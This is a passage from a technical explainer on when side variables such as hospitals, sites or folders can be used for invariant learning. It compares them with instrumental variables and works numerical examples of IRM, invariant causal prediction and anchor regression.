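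| The stable features cause the label, and the hidden cause also affects it directly | review text and whether readers found it helpful | the features on their own | MMD, DANN, CORAL |

MMD, DANN and CORAL all make the learned features look alike across environments. MMD compares their distributions, CORAL compares their covariances, and DANN trains a second network to predict the environment from the features while training the features to make that prediction fail. C-MMD and CDANN do the same within each class. VREx penalises differences in loss between environments. In the last row, even the right features may not give a usable fixed predictor, because the hidden cause can change how the features relate to the label.

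Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence constraint is valid for every graph they consider. They suggest this explains why each method does well on some benchmark datasets and badly on others.

### An experiment with the wrong independence

Wang and Veitch tested the mismatch with two features standing for shape and colour, each coded +1 or −1. Shape matches the label 75% of the time. Colour matches it 90%, 80%, 85% and 95% of the time in four training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment, where the labels are balanced. In one version the label causes shape, and the share of examples with label −1 is 90%, 10%, 70% and 30% in the four training environments. In the other version shape causes the label, and those are the shares of examples with shape −1. The table gives the learned log-odds of label +1, where 1.1 corresponds to a probability of 0.75. The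 last row is calculated from the signs of these scores.

| Shape, colour | Label causes shape, IRMv1 | Label causes shape, IRMv1 with label weights | Shape causes label, IRMv1 | Shape causes label, IRMv1 with label weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 2.53 | 1.16 | 1.1 | 0 |
| +1, −1 | −0.93 | 1.08 | 1.1 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | −0.08 | −1.11 | −1.1 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | −3.19 | −1.03 | −1.1 | 0 |
| Test accuracy | 42.5% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

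When the label causes shape, unweighted IRMv1 still relies on colour and does worse than chance in the test environment. Weighting fixes this completely. When shape causes the label, the same weights make the previously stable relation between shape and label vary across environments. Shape then matches the label 61% of the time in two of the environments and 72% in the other two, so no informative predictor is best in all four, and the method learns nothing.

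Wang and Veitch used a toy problem with unusually large changes in label frequency and chose a noise level at which the practical penalty is known to work. The lesson about weights still matters, because anyone who balances the labels has assumed a causal direction, perhaps unknowingly. Wang and Veitch report that practitioners routinely do this when they use invariant risk minimization, often without documenting it.

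The same pattern appears in text data. Veitch and colleagues trained models to predict from a review whether the product carried a "Clothing" tag, with the tone of the review as the nuisance factor. The product type influences the text, so the matching penalty compares positive and negative reviews within each class. A penalty that ignored the class made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty. On a task where the text causes the label, predicting whether readers would find a review helpful, the penalty that ignored the class worked better than the within-class penalty.

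The opposite mistake also lowers accuracy. Jiang and Veitch's method, ACTIR, learns a stable and an unstable predictor and requires them to be independent given the label. On tumour images from several hospitals, it reached 77.7% accuracy at an unseen hospital, against 71.6% for invariant risk minimization and 70.8% for ordinary training. But in a simulation where a feature caused the label and also influenced the spurious feature, ACTIR reached 43.5%, against 69.6% for invariant risk minimization.

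### What to settle before judging a side variable

An analyst first has to decide whether the label causes the features the model should rely on or the features cause the label. If the label records whether a patient has the disease, the disease caused the image. If it records what a reader wrote down after looking at the image, the image caused the label, and differences between readers violate the preserving condition. The way people collected the data often determines the direction of causation. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, annotators received a label such as "contradiction" and wrote a sentence to fit it, so Veitch and colleagues treat the label as a cause of the text.

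The reason a recorded attribute is correlated with the label also matters. Kaur and colleagues show that if the label causes the stable features, the analyst can compare examples within each class regardless of whether the attribute is an effect of the label, shares a hidden cause with it, or became linked to it through selection. If the features cause the label, comparing within classes is wrong when the attribute and the label share a hidden cause. Kaur and colleagues advise comparing only within each environment where the stable features may differ between environments. On photographs of toys whose lighting depended on the type of toy, accuracy was 72.7% with a penalty that ignored the class, 79.7% with one that compared examples within classes, and 85.4% with one that compared them within both classes and environments. Ordinary training, which did not use the lighting records, reached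 65.5%.

Many datasets contain both causes and effects of the label. Suppose that 80% of older patients and 50% of younger ones have the disease at every clinic, and that the clinics differ only in their mix of ages. A patient with the sign then has a 0.92 chance of disease if older and a 0.75 chance if younger, whichever clinic they attend. The clinic meets the preserving condition for age and sign together, but not for the sign alone. Weighting by label is unnecessary here and would distort the relation between age and disease. So when the causes of the differences in label frequency are recorded, including them as features is better than weighting.

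If the clinics also differ in something unrecorded, such as referral rules, the disease rate at a given age differs between them, and the prediction from age and sign is no longer stable. The sign may still meet the replacement condition among patients of the same age. If it does, the analyst can compute the label weights separately for each age group.

*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) covers the case where the label mechanism itself changes. The method needs unlabelled data from the new site and an effect of the label whose average, given the label and certain other features, is the same at every site. It recovers the label frequency at each value of those other features by the calculation that gave 0.80 above. For example, if 70% of older patients at a new clinic show the sign, 90% of the older patients there are ill. The calculation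 fails when the average is the same for every label. Goddard and Xiang note that the general problem, where the features include both causes and effects of the label, remains open.

When it is unclear whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label, the safest side variable is one that changes only how the spurious feature arises, like the scanner that tints the image, because it qualifies in both cases. Unequal label frequencies across the variable's values are a warning that the assumed direction will affect the result. Wang and Veitch also recommend altering the training images in ways that cannot change the label, such as varying the brightness of a retinal photograph. This helps in either case, but the analyst must know some of the nuisance factors in advance.

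## How the conditions compare with those on an instrumental variable

Economists cannot measure how much education raises earnings simply by comparing people with more and less schooling. Ambition, for example, may lead people both to study longer and to earn more, and surveys seldom record it. A hidden confounder like this makes the gap in earnings larger than the effect of education.

One way to avoid the problem is to use the distance from a pupil's home to the nearest college. Suppose pupils who grow up near a college complete, on average, half a year more education than other pupils and later earn 4% more. If distance is unrelated to ambition and influences earnings only through education, the extra half-year accounts for the whole 4%, so a full year raises earnings by about 8%. Distance is then an instrumental variable, or instrument, for the effect of education (the treatment) on earnings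 (the outcome). Two-stage least squares extends this calculation to instruments with many values. It first predicts the treatment from the instrument and then regresses the outcome on the predicted treatment.

An instrument has to meet three assumptions:

1. **Relevance.** The instrument changes the treatment.
2. **No hidden common cause.** Nothing unrecorded influences both the instrument and the outcome.
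3. **No direct effect.** The instrument influences the outcome only through the treatment.

### The counterpart of each assumption

The conditions on a side variable resemble the assumptions on an instrumental variable, with the label in place of the outcome and the stable features in place of the treatment.

| Instrumental variable | Environment variable | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| It changes the treatment | It changes the link between the spurious features and the label (penalty methods) or shifts the causes of the label (invariant causal prediction) | An environment variable need not cause any feature |
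| It shares no hidden cause with the outcome | It shares no hidden cause with the label | An environment variable may be an effect of a stable feature |
| It has no direct effect on the outcome | It has no direct effect on the label | None |
| The treatment and the outcome may share a hidden cause | The stable features and the label must share no hidden cause that would make the label depend on the environment | Instruments exist to deal with this case |

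*Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* defines an environment variable as one that neither directly affects the label nor descends from it, and compares the first condition with the usual assumption that an instrument does not directly affect the outcome. It also notes that analysts who use an instrument usually take the causal graph as known and want to measure the strength of one arrow, whereas invariant causal prediction also tries to find the arrows.

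### A valid instrument that breaks the preserving condition

The last row of the table matters most in practice because hidden confounders are common. In the earlier example, a lottery assigned patients to hospitals with different treatment policies, and the hospital still predicted recovery among patients with the same treatment. The following model is a numerical example of such a case.

Let X be the dose of a drug and Y a score for side effects, both measured from a reference level so that they can be negative. Let H be the severity of the illness, which doctors notice but do not record. Sicker patients get higher doses and also have more side effects:

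X = m + H + noise

Y = X + H + noise

The hospital's policy, m, is 0 at the cautious hospital and 2 at the generous one. Severity and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. One extra unit of dose raises the score by 1. A lottery sends half of the patients to each hospital.

The hospital is a valid instrument because it changes the dose, the lottery rules out a common cause of hospital and score, and the policy affects the score only through the dose. The average dose and the average score are both 2 points higher at the generous hospital, so the instrumental estimate is 2/2 = 1, which is correct.

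The same hospital fails the preserving condition. When a patient's dose exceeds the hospital's average, half of the excess is due to severity on average, because severity and noise vary equally. The expected severity at dose X is therefore (X − m)/2, and the expected score is

X + (X − m)/2 = 1.5X − m/2.

The regression of score on dose has a slope of 1.5 at both hospitals, but its intercept is 0 at the cautious hospital and −1 at the generous one. A patient with a dose of 2 has an expected score of 3 at the cautious hospital, where that dose is a sign of severe illness, and 2 at the generous hospital, where it is routine.

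Invariant causal prediction selects no features here. It rejects dose alone because the intercepts differ between the hospitals, and it rejects the empty set because the average scores differ. The penalised objective of Lin and colleagues, with squared error as the loss, keeps dose but fits one line to both hospitals. The slope of that line is 4/3, which is neither the causal effect nor the best slope at either hospital. Recording severity as a feature would make the split by hospital valid, because patients with equal dose and severity would then have the same distribution of scores at both hospitals.

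### Comparing residuals instead of predictions

Peters and colleagues propose a weaker form of invariance that can hold even when there is a hidden confounder. In the example, Y − X equals H plus noise. It has mean 0 and variance 2 at both hospitals because the lottery makes severity independent of the hospital. The distribution of the score minus the true effect of the dose is therefore the same at both hospitals, even though the distribution of the score at a given dose differs.

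Their modified test accepts a set of features if some choice of coefficients gives the residual (the label minus the weighted sum of those features) the same distribution in every environment. It drops the requirement that the residual be independent of the features, which cannot hold when a hidden variable influences both. For a coefficient b on dose, the average residual is (1 − b)m, which is the same in every hospital only if b = 1. Leaving out dose sets b to 0 and fails the test, so every set that passes includes dose, and the method returns dose.

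The ordinary version's guarantee against false causes still holds with hidden variables. If the label is a weighted sum of its causes plus some function of hidden variables and noise, and the environment is independent of those hidden variables and the noise, then the true causes pass the test with probability at least 1 − α. Hidden variables and even the label itself may influence the features. The analyst must still not split the data on the label, one of its descendants or a hidden variable.

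The weaker test takes a lot of computation. In the ordinary version, the analyst only has to test the coefficients from a regression. With a hidden confounder, the regression gives the wrong coefficients (1.5 in the example), so the analyst has to search over all possible coefficients. Peters and colleagues note that testing a grid of values takes time exponential in the number of features.

The causal rule, which predicts the score by the dose, is also less accurate at the training hospitals. It has a mean squared error of 2 at every hospital, while the best rule for each training hospital has an error of 1.5. The causal rule does not use the dose as evidence of severity, although doing so improves predictions wherever dosing policy stays the same.

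### One variable, several causes

Two-stage least squares needs at least as many instruments as treatments. Suppose two drugs affect the score, with true effects of 1 and 2, and the generous hospital raises the average dose of each by 1. The average score then rises by 3, which is consistent with any pair of effects that adds up to 3, such as 3 and 0. A third hospital that raises the two doses in a different proportion would make it possible to determine both effects. A side variable with k values supplies at most k − 1 instruments, one for each comparison with a reference value.

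The residual test can do better with only two environments because it compares whole distributions as well as averages. Suppose the hospitals have the same average doses, but doctors at the second hospital vary both doses more, adding independent variation with variance 1 to each. If the assumed effects are b₁ and b₂, the variance of the residual at the second hospital exceeds the variance at the first by

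(1 − b₁)² + (2 − b₂)².

This is zero only at the true effects. Assumed effects of 3 and 0 would leave an excess of 8. An instrumental analysis would fail because the average doses are equal, so it would have to divide by zero.

Peters and colleagues prove this for any number of features, provided that the extra variation has a covariance matrix of full rank, meaning that every weighted combination of the features receives some of it. If the doctors always raised or lowered the two doses together by the same amount, the excess variance would be (3 − b₁ − b₂)², and effects of 3 and 0 would fit as well as the true ones. One binary variable can therefore identify many causes, but only if it disturbs them separately.

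Without a hidden confounder, invariant causal prediction can also find several causes from two environments, as it did when the second environment changed the noise of every variable at once.

### Weak instruments and weak environments

An instrument is weak if it barely changes the treatment. Suppose the two hospitals differ in policy by only 0.1 instead of 2, and each treats 100 patients. The difference in average dose between the two groups then has a standard error of 0.2, twice the true difference. Most of the observed gap comes from chance, and a group that got higher doses by chance was probably also sicker by chance. The instrumental estimate then tends towards the confounded slope of 1.5 instead of the true effect of 1.

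A weak instrument also magnifies small violations of the other assumptions. Suppose the hospital with the higher doses raises the score by 0.05 in some other way, such as through a different diet. The error in the estimate is then 0.05 divided by the difference in average dose. If the difference is 2, the error is only 0.025. If it is 0.1, the error is 0.5, and the estimate converges to 1.5 instead of 1 as the number of patients grows.

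Peters and colleagues contrast this with the invariance approach, where a weak environment variable leads to wide confidence intervals and few selected causes. In the example with 100 patients per hospital, no coefficient on dose produces a gap in average residual of more than 0.6 standard errors, so the test cannot reject any coefficient, including zero. The empty set passes the test and the method returns no causes, which is uninformative but not false.

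The residual test's advantage is its honest interval, but violations of the conditions can still bias its estimate. With unlimited data and a direct effect of 0.05, the residuals match at a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 1, so the test gives the same wrong estimate as the instrument. Peters and colleagues say that a direct effect usually reduces power rather than leading to false conclusions. In this example, that holds for the choice of features, because dose is a real cause, but not for the size of the effect.

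### Side variables with recorded causes

An instrument must not share a hidden cause with the outcome, and if the two share a recorded cause, simple comparisons between groups also fail. For example, if the instrument is how near a family lives to a college, family income might influence both that distance and how much the child later earns. The analyst then has to adjust for income in both stages of the calculation. With an environment variable, the test already adjusts for income if it is one of the recorded features, because the method examines the outcome given those features.

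A side variable can even be an effect of a stable feature, like the batches of images that a clerk sorted by shape. Suppose a nurse at the cautious hospital sorts patients into two wards by dose alone, putting those with higher doses in ward B. The preserving condition holds, as it did for the batches, and the regression line is 1.5X in both wards. But the ward is useless as an instrument because patients in ward B are sicker on average. The gap in average score divided by the gap in average dose is therefore 1.5 instead of 1.

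The lottery makes the hospital a valid instrument but breaks the preserving condition, while the ward meets the preserving condition but is an invalid instrument. An analyst should use a slope of 1.5 to predict the scores of patients whose doctors choose doses as before, and a slope of 1 to decide what dose to give.

This also shows that a feature can look stable across a split even when its relation to the label is not purely causal. The slope of 1.5 includes the effect of severity, and it stays the same in both wards only because doctors choose doses the same way in both. If the dosing policy changes later, the line will change too.

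### The distance to college in both roles

The study of educational attainment by Peters and colleagues, described earlier, split pupils by distance to the nearest college to find the causes of earning a degree. Education is the outcome in that study, whereas it was the treatment in the earnings example.

As an instrument for education, distance to college must influence how long pupils study, and this influence must not come from family background, which also affects earnings. As an environment variable for predicting a degree, distance must not affect whether pupils get one once their recorded attributes, mostly background and test scores, are taken into account. If a short journey makes a degree more likely among pupils with identical records, distance satisfies the economists' relevance assumption but violates the preserving condition. Distance can therefore hardly be both a good instrument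 for education and a good environment variable for predicting it, unless the recorded attributes capture everything that a short journey changes.

Peters and colleagues assume that distance has no such direct influence, but they note that it need not meet all the usual assumptions about instruments.

With a fairly weak split, 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets of the 13 attributes passed, and only the confidence intervals for test score and father's education excluded zero. Each attribute's interval combines the intervals from all the sets that passed, and a set that omits the attribute contributes a zero.

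All 6,144 sets that lack at least one of the two attributes therefore failed, while about three quarters of the 2,048 sets that contain both passed. Distance thus gave strong evidence that the two attributes matter and almost none about the other eleven. Family income and the mother's education may well influence whether a pupil earns a degree, and the study provides no evidence against this.

Because the true causes are unknown here, Peters and colleagues do not compare their method with others on these data. The finding about test scores is plausible, but it depends on the assumption about distance, and a test score may partly be a proxy for ability or motivation that the survey did not record.

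### Anchor regression

Both the preserving condition and the instrumental assumptions rule out a side variable that influences the label directly. Many real variables do, such as hospital identity when hospitals differ in ways nobody has recorded. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) drops this requirement. Its side variable, called an anchor, may influence the features, the label and the hidden variables, but it must be exogenous, meaning that nothing in the system influences it.

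Anchor regression fits a linear model and divides each residual into two parts. For an anchor with separate categories, such as hospitals, these are the average residual in the example's own hospital and the deviation from that average. The method chooses the coefficients that minimise

average of (deviation from the hospital's average residual)² + γ · average of (hospital's average residual)².

The number γ sets how heavily the method penalises hospitals where the model predicts too high or too low on average. Three values of γ correspond to familiar methods:

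- **γ = 0** ignores differences between hospitals and fits only the variation within them. Statisticians call this partialling out the anchor.
- **γ = 1** weights both parts equally and gives ordinary least squares.
- **γ → ∞** makes the average residual as close to zero as possible in every hospital, which gives the two-stage least squares solution when that solution is unique.

In the dose example, the two training hospitals have average doses of 0 and 2. The coefficient on dose is (γ + 3)/(γ + 2), which falls from 1.5 at γ = 0 to 1.33 at γ = 1 and approaches the causal effect of 1 as γ grows. The table gives the mean squared error of each choice at a new hospital with a different dosing policy.

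| γ | Coefficient on dose | Error, average dose 1 | Error, average dose 2 | Error, average dose 3.24 | Error, average dose 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (partialling out) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 7.75 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 2.11 | 4.33 |
| 5 | 1.14 | 1.76 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 2.27 |
| ∞ (instrumental variable) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Each value of γ predicts best for some new hospitals, but the causal coefficient is the best of the four only when the new hospital's average dose is more than about 3.5 from the midpoint of the training hospitals, which are each only 1 from that midpoint. Rothenhäusler and colleagues analyse a similar model in which the hidden variable has twice the effect on the outcome. Partialling out gives a coefficient of 2, least squares about 1.66 and the instrument 1. When the feature shifts by 1.8, coefficients between 1 and 1.66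 predict better than all three.

### What the penalty guarantees

The table illustrates a general theorem. In the dose example, a hospital whose average dose lies t away from the training midpoint has an average residual of (1 − b)t, where b is the coefficient. The rest of the error comes from severity and noise and does not depend on t, so the total error is a fixed amount plus (1 − b)²t².

At both training hospitals t² = 1, so the penalty term in the objective is γ(1 − b)², which equals the extra error at a hospital where t² = γ. Minimising the objective therefore minimises the worst error over all hospitals whose average dose is within √γ of the midpoint. At γ = 5, this covers average doses from −1.24 to 3.24, and in the table γ = 5 gives the lowest error at the edge of this range.

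Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove this for linear models with any number of features, anchors and hidden variables. The objective equals the largest mean squared error over all shifts in the directions the anchor moved the training data, up to √γ times as strong as the shifts seen there. The result does not require the anchor to be a valid instrument.

An example shows what the guarantee means when the instrumental assumptions fail. Suppose the two hospitals have the same dosing policy, but one admits sicker patients, so that average severity differs by 2. The average dose then differs by 2 and the average score by 4. As γ grows, the coefficient on dose approaches 2, which is twice the causal effect. This helps prediction if future hospitals also differ in severity, because dose acts as a measure of severity. The rule with coefficient 2 has an error of 2 however sick the patients are, while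 the causal rule has an error of 2 + t², where t is the shift in severity.

Knowing the true causal effect is therefore not always enough to predict well in new places. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also show this in a simulation where a hidden variable shifts. The true direct effect predicted worse than partialling out, least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5 at every size of shift. Predicting from the features that cause the label gives the best protection against changes in the features themselves, but not against changes in hidden variables.

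### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem covers only shifts in directions that appear in the training data. If the training hospitals differ only in severity, a large γ gives the coefficient of 2. That rule fails at a new hospital that changes only its dosing policy, where its error is 2 + t², with t now the shift in policy. Collecting data from hospitals that vary in both severity and policy would protect against both shifts, with some loss of accuracy.

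The theorem also assumes that environments differ only by constants added to the variables. It doesn't cover a new hospital where the drug has a different effect or the noise is larger. In the running example of shape and colour, the strength of a spurious relation changes while the averages stay the same. Shape and colour are balanced in both environments, so a linear model has the same average residual in each and the anchor penalty is zero. Anchor regression would therefore rely on colour at every γ, although the invariance penalty detects the change. The two penalties respond to different kinds of variation, and neither is simply a weaker version of the other.

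If invalid instruments are allowed, the coefficients generally lose their causal meaning, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe an exception. They call a model anchor stable if the coefficients at γ = 0 and in the limit of large γ agree, in which case every γ gives the same coefficients. Under further assumptions, including that the anchors influence every feature directly, these coefficients equal the causal effects and there is no hidden confounder. In the original dose example the two coefficients are 1.5 and 1, so the check for anchor stability correctly fails.

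The check can also pass when it should not. Suppose the generous hospital raises the average dose by 2 and adds 1 to the score by a separate route. The average score is then 3 points higher, and both ends of the range give 1.5, although the true effect is 1 and severity still confounds the relation. The check passes because the direct effect exactly cancels the difference in intercepts. An exact cancellation is unlikely in nature, and the theorem rules it out by assumption, but a near-cancellation would be hard to notice in a finite sample.

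Rothenhäusler and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. They had 17,379 records from 2011 and 2012 and used the day as the anchor. Setting γ to about 2 lowered the error on bad days (the 90th percentile of the daily error) by about 10% compared with least squares. For the easiest days, a γ below 1 was best. They found the best γ from the test data, so the estimated gain is somewhat optimistic.

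### A test on intensive-care data

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, tried the method on 400,000 patients from nine databases in North America, Europe and China. They expect hidden confounding in such data because doctors give drugs that raise blood pressure mostly to very ill patients. The drugs raise blood pressure in every hospital, but their use also predicts death, and how strongly it does so depends on each hospital's treatment policy.

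The models predicted blood levels of creatinine and lactate some hours ahead, as well as acute kidney injury and circulatory failure. The database served as the anchor. The researchers tested on each of six core databases after training on the other five. They used three more databases only for testing, because their patients or records were very different. One covers children in a Chinese hospital, one covers Chinese patients with suspected infections, and one covers hospitals around Chicago with sparser records.

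Londschien and colleagues tested the linear method and a new version they call anchor boosting, which adds small decision trees one after another to reduce the same penalised loss. The worst-case guarantee does not extend to anchor boosting.

For creatinine, a suitable γ above 1 lowered the tree model's squared error by about 1% on four of the nine databases and by about 3% on the children's hospital. The linear model improved by about 1% to 3% on three databases, again including the children's hospital. For kidney injury, precision averaged over all detection thresholds rose by about 4% at the children's hospital and by about 1% on some others. Other databases showed no clear gain.

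Londschien and colleagues also expressed the 1% gain as a number of patients. They asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train its own model that predicts as well as the imported one. On several databases, matching the best anchor model took about twice as many local patients as matching the model without the penalty. The number was small where the hospital was very different from the training hospitals. At the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match any imported model of creatinine. At such a site, collecting some local data may help more than any choice of penalty.

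These gains come from the best γ for each database, which an analyst would not know in advance. The researchers also selected γ by leaving out one training database at a time and checking the predictions on it. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three that differ most. The theory suggests setting γ by how much larger the new shift is than the shifts in training, which is rarely known. In the linear models, the best γ also fell by a factor of about 10 whenever ordinary regularisation (the penalty on large coefficients) rose by a factor of 10, so it depends on more than the size of the shift.

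The theory also assumes that, apart from the shifts, prediction is equally hard at every hospital. In these data, the difference in error between databases was much larger than any gain from the penalty.

When predicting lactate, Londschien and colleagues tried other anchors in place of the database, such as the diagnosis codes, even the patient's identity, and a combination that included admission type, ward, insurance and year. Every anchor could improve the linear model on three databases. Staff usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the patient's condition influences the codes, which violates exogeneity. The researchers take the improvement with these codes as a sign that the method tolerates some violations, and they suggest that analysts without a purely exogenous variable may still benefit.

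The theory gives no reason to expect that in general. If the anchor in the dose example were a noisy copy of the score, a large γ would raise the coefficient on dose up to 1.75, further from the causal effect of 1 than the least-squares value of 1.33. The diagnosis codes may have helped because they mostly separate types of patient, such as surgical and cardiac cases, and only partly record the outcome. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from others. It measures prediction error at new hospitals, so it cannot show that the codes separate stable features from spurious ones.

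## How far data can show whether the conditions hold

The preserving condition requires the label to be independent of the side variable given the stable features. An analyst cannot test this directly before using the method, because the method's purpose is to find those features. Without a trusted list of them, the analyst can only test whether some set of features satisfies the condition.

The folders that software sorted by colour show why this is a weaker question. Suppose an analyst has unlimited records of shape, colour, label and folder. Two processes produce exactly the same records:

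- Shape causes the label, the label causes colour, and the software sorts by colour. Shape is the stable feature and the folder violates the preserving condition.
- Colour causes the label, the label causes shape, and the software sorts by colour. Colour is the stable feature and the folder meets both conditions.

Under either process, the invariance penalty applies to shape, not colour. An analyst can therefore use the side variable to identify the stable feature only if they already have a reason to think the variable is valid.

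### What the data can refute

Data can contradict the claim that a set of features is stable. Suppose shape matches the label 75% of the time at site A. At site B, annotators assign label 1 more readily, giving it to 90% of the 1-shapes and 50% of the 0-shapes. Colour matches the label 85% of the time at both sites.

| Features used | Case compared | Chance of label 1, site A | Chance of label 1, site B |
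|---|---|---|---|
| None | all images | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Shape | shape 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Colour | colour 1 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Shape and colour | both 1 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

With enough images, all four sets fail the invariance test. If the preserving condition held and the recorded features included the stable ones, the set of stable features would pass, apart from the small chance of a false rejection. So at least one of the analyst's assumptions is false, but the data do not show which. The site may affect the label directly, as it does here, or it may share a hidden cause with the label. The dataset may lack a stable feature, or the test may use a linear model when the true relation is curved.

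A set that passes is much weaker evidence, since colour passes across the folders under both processes above.

### The comparison with over-identification tests

Economists face the same limit with instrumental variables. One binary instrument for one treatment gives one equation with one unknown, so as long as the instrument shifts the treatment, there is always an estimate and no second equation to check it against. With more instruments than treatments, economists can run an over-identification test, which checks whether the separate instruments give the same estimate.

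Suppose three hospitals have average doses of 0, 2 and 4. If their average side-effect scores are 0, 2 and 7, comparing the first two hospitals gives an effect of 1 per unit of dose, while comparing the first and third gives 1.75. If the effect is the same everywhere, at least one comparison must be invalid. If the scores are instead 0, 3 and 6, both comparisons give 1.5. But this agreement doesn't show that the comparisons are valid, because they could share a bias. For example, the true effect could be 1, with hospitals that give higher doses also raising the score in some other way by 0.5 per unit of dose.

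An invariance test can reject a feature even with a single binary side variable. For shape to pass, each of the two shapes must have the same label distribution at both sites, and the analyst has no coefficient to adjust to make them match. The analyst does have freedom in choosing features, because the assumptions survive if any one set of features passes.

Two side variables can contradict each other, as two instruments can. In the running example, there is a penalty on colour but not on shape under the genuine environments, and the reverse is true under the folders. No set of features, including the empty one, passes under both variables, so at least one of them is invalid. Deciding which still requires knowing how the folders were created.

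### What an empty result means

When every set fails, invariant causal prediction has no sets to intersect, and *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* defines the output as empty. The output is also empty in two other situations that do not cast doubt on the side variable, so an analyst needs the list of passing sets to tell the cases apart.

| What happened | Example | What it suggests |
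|---|---|---|
| The empty set passed | the genuine environments of the running example | the label's distribution does not differ detectably between groups |
| Several sets passed but share no feature | fertility rates across continents | the data cannot separate similar features |
| No set passed | the generous annotators | a condition or a modelling assumption is false |

The fertility study falls in the middle row. At a 10% significance level, three sets of country statistics passed. One contained only under-five mortality, another contained infant mortality, imports and the urban share of the population, and the third contained infant mortality, education spending, exports and income per head. The two mortality rates are so highly correlated that either can stand in for the other, so the intersection of the three sets is empty.

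The study draws further conclusions from such results using what it calls defining sets. A defining set is a smallest possible group of features that includes at least one feature from every passing set. Infant mortality and under-five mortality form one here. If the assumptions hold and the test is accurate, at least one of the two causes the fertility rate with probability at least 90%, although the data cannot show which.

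A violated condition does not always lead to the bottom row. In the office that changed its labelling guidelines, shape matched the label 80% of the time before the change and 70% after it, but the label frequency was 0.5 in both periods. The empty set therefore passes, and the analyst sees the same result as with valid environments. Peters and colleagues prove that no set can pass when the environment acts directly on the label, but their proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from numbers that happen to cancel. An exact balance like this one would be a coincidence in nature, but it is more likely in a dataset whose curators balanced the classes within each group.

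### When a wrong set passes

A hidden confounder can lead invariant causal prediction to return an indirect cause of the label instead of a direct one. Suppose a hospital's protocol sets a target dose for each patient, the target influences the dose the patient receives, and unrecorded severity influences both that dose and the outcome. The actual dose is a collider, so it fails the invariance test on its own. The target passes, with or without the actual dose, because conditioning on it blocks the hospital's only route to the outcome. The method therefore returns the target, which affects the outcome only through the actual dose.

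Peters and colleagues prove that the intersection of the passing sets contains only ancestors of the label, given faithfulness and an environment variable with no arrows into it. If a passing set contains features that are not ancestors of the label, at least one of them influences no other feature in the set. Dropping that feature cannot open a path between the environment and the label. Such a path would have to leave the dropped feature along an outgoing arrow. Because the feature influences neither the label nor the environment, the path must then reach a collider, which no feature in the set opens. Repeating the step leaves a passing set made up only of ancestors, so the intersection contains only ancestors too.

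This guarantee does not cover the colour folders because the causal graph has an arrow from colour to folder. The path from label to colour to folder has no collider, so it is open unless we condition on colour.

A wrong model can also defeat the guarantee. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* gives an example with one cause, X1, and one effect, X2:

Y = X1 + 0.5·X1² + noise

X2 = X1² + (noise in Y) + (further noise)

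The environment shifts X1, and the two noise terms have the same variance. A straight-line model on X1 alone leaves the curved part in the errors, so its errors differ between environments and the true set fails. With both features, the best prediction is exactly X1 + 0.5·X2, because half of X2 supplies the missing curve, and its errors are the same in every environment. The only passing set therefore includes X2, an effect of the label, and the method reports X2 as a cause. This happens only when the numbers match closely, but the analyst gets no empty result as a warning.

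Peters and colleagues studied the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated poor fit as a warning, and made no prediction for a target gene unless at least one set of features fit well, with a p-value above 0.1. With their faster test, they predicted eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check against the deletion of the supposed cause, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time. When they lowered the cutoff to 0.01, the faster test was correct on nine of 21 pairs. Their slower test did not get worse at the looser cutoff (six of seven correct, compared with three of four at 0.1), so the evidence for the stricter cutoff rests on few pairs.

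### Why penalised learners give no such warning

With the clerk's column as the side variable, every set of features has a penalty well above zero, the same pattern as when every set fails a test. But a penalised learner compares the totals only with one another, not with zero, so it still returns a predictor, without any warning that no set is stable.

An analyst could examine the penalty that remains after training, but it is hard to interpret. Estimation error makes the penalty positive even for stable features, so the analyst needs a hypothesis test to judge whether it is larger than chance would produce. A network that learns its own features also has no finite list of candidate feature sets to check, so a large penalty may only mean that training failed to find a stable representation. A penalty near zero does not show that the conditions hold either, because colour has no penalty across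 the folders.

### Whether the side variable predicts the label

A simpler check is whether the side variable is correlated with the label. This doesn't require knowing the stable features, and it seems to match the idea that the variable should carry no information of its own about the label. The table applies this check to four side variables in the running example, each of which splits the images into two equal groups.

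| Side variable | Label frequency in the two groups | Chance of label 1 at shape 1 | Correlated with the label? | Preserving condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.75 | no | holds |
| Guideline change that reverses the rule | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.25 | no | fails |
| Site with more 1-shapes | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.75, 0.75 | yes | holds |
| Clerk's column | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.92, 0.43 | yes | fails |

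In the second row, the annotators swap the two labels under new guidelines. Each shape makes up half of the images in both periods, so label 1 stays at 50% although the label mechanism has reversed. The penalty on shape is 0.189 bits. In the third row, 90% of the images at one site and 50% at the other have shape 1. The frequency of label 1 at the first site is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, and the mechanism is the same at both sites. A low correlation between the metadata variable and the label is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the condition.

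Discarding the third variable would especially hurt invariant causal prediction, which can reject the empty set only if the label frequency varies across environments.

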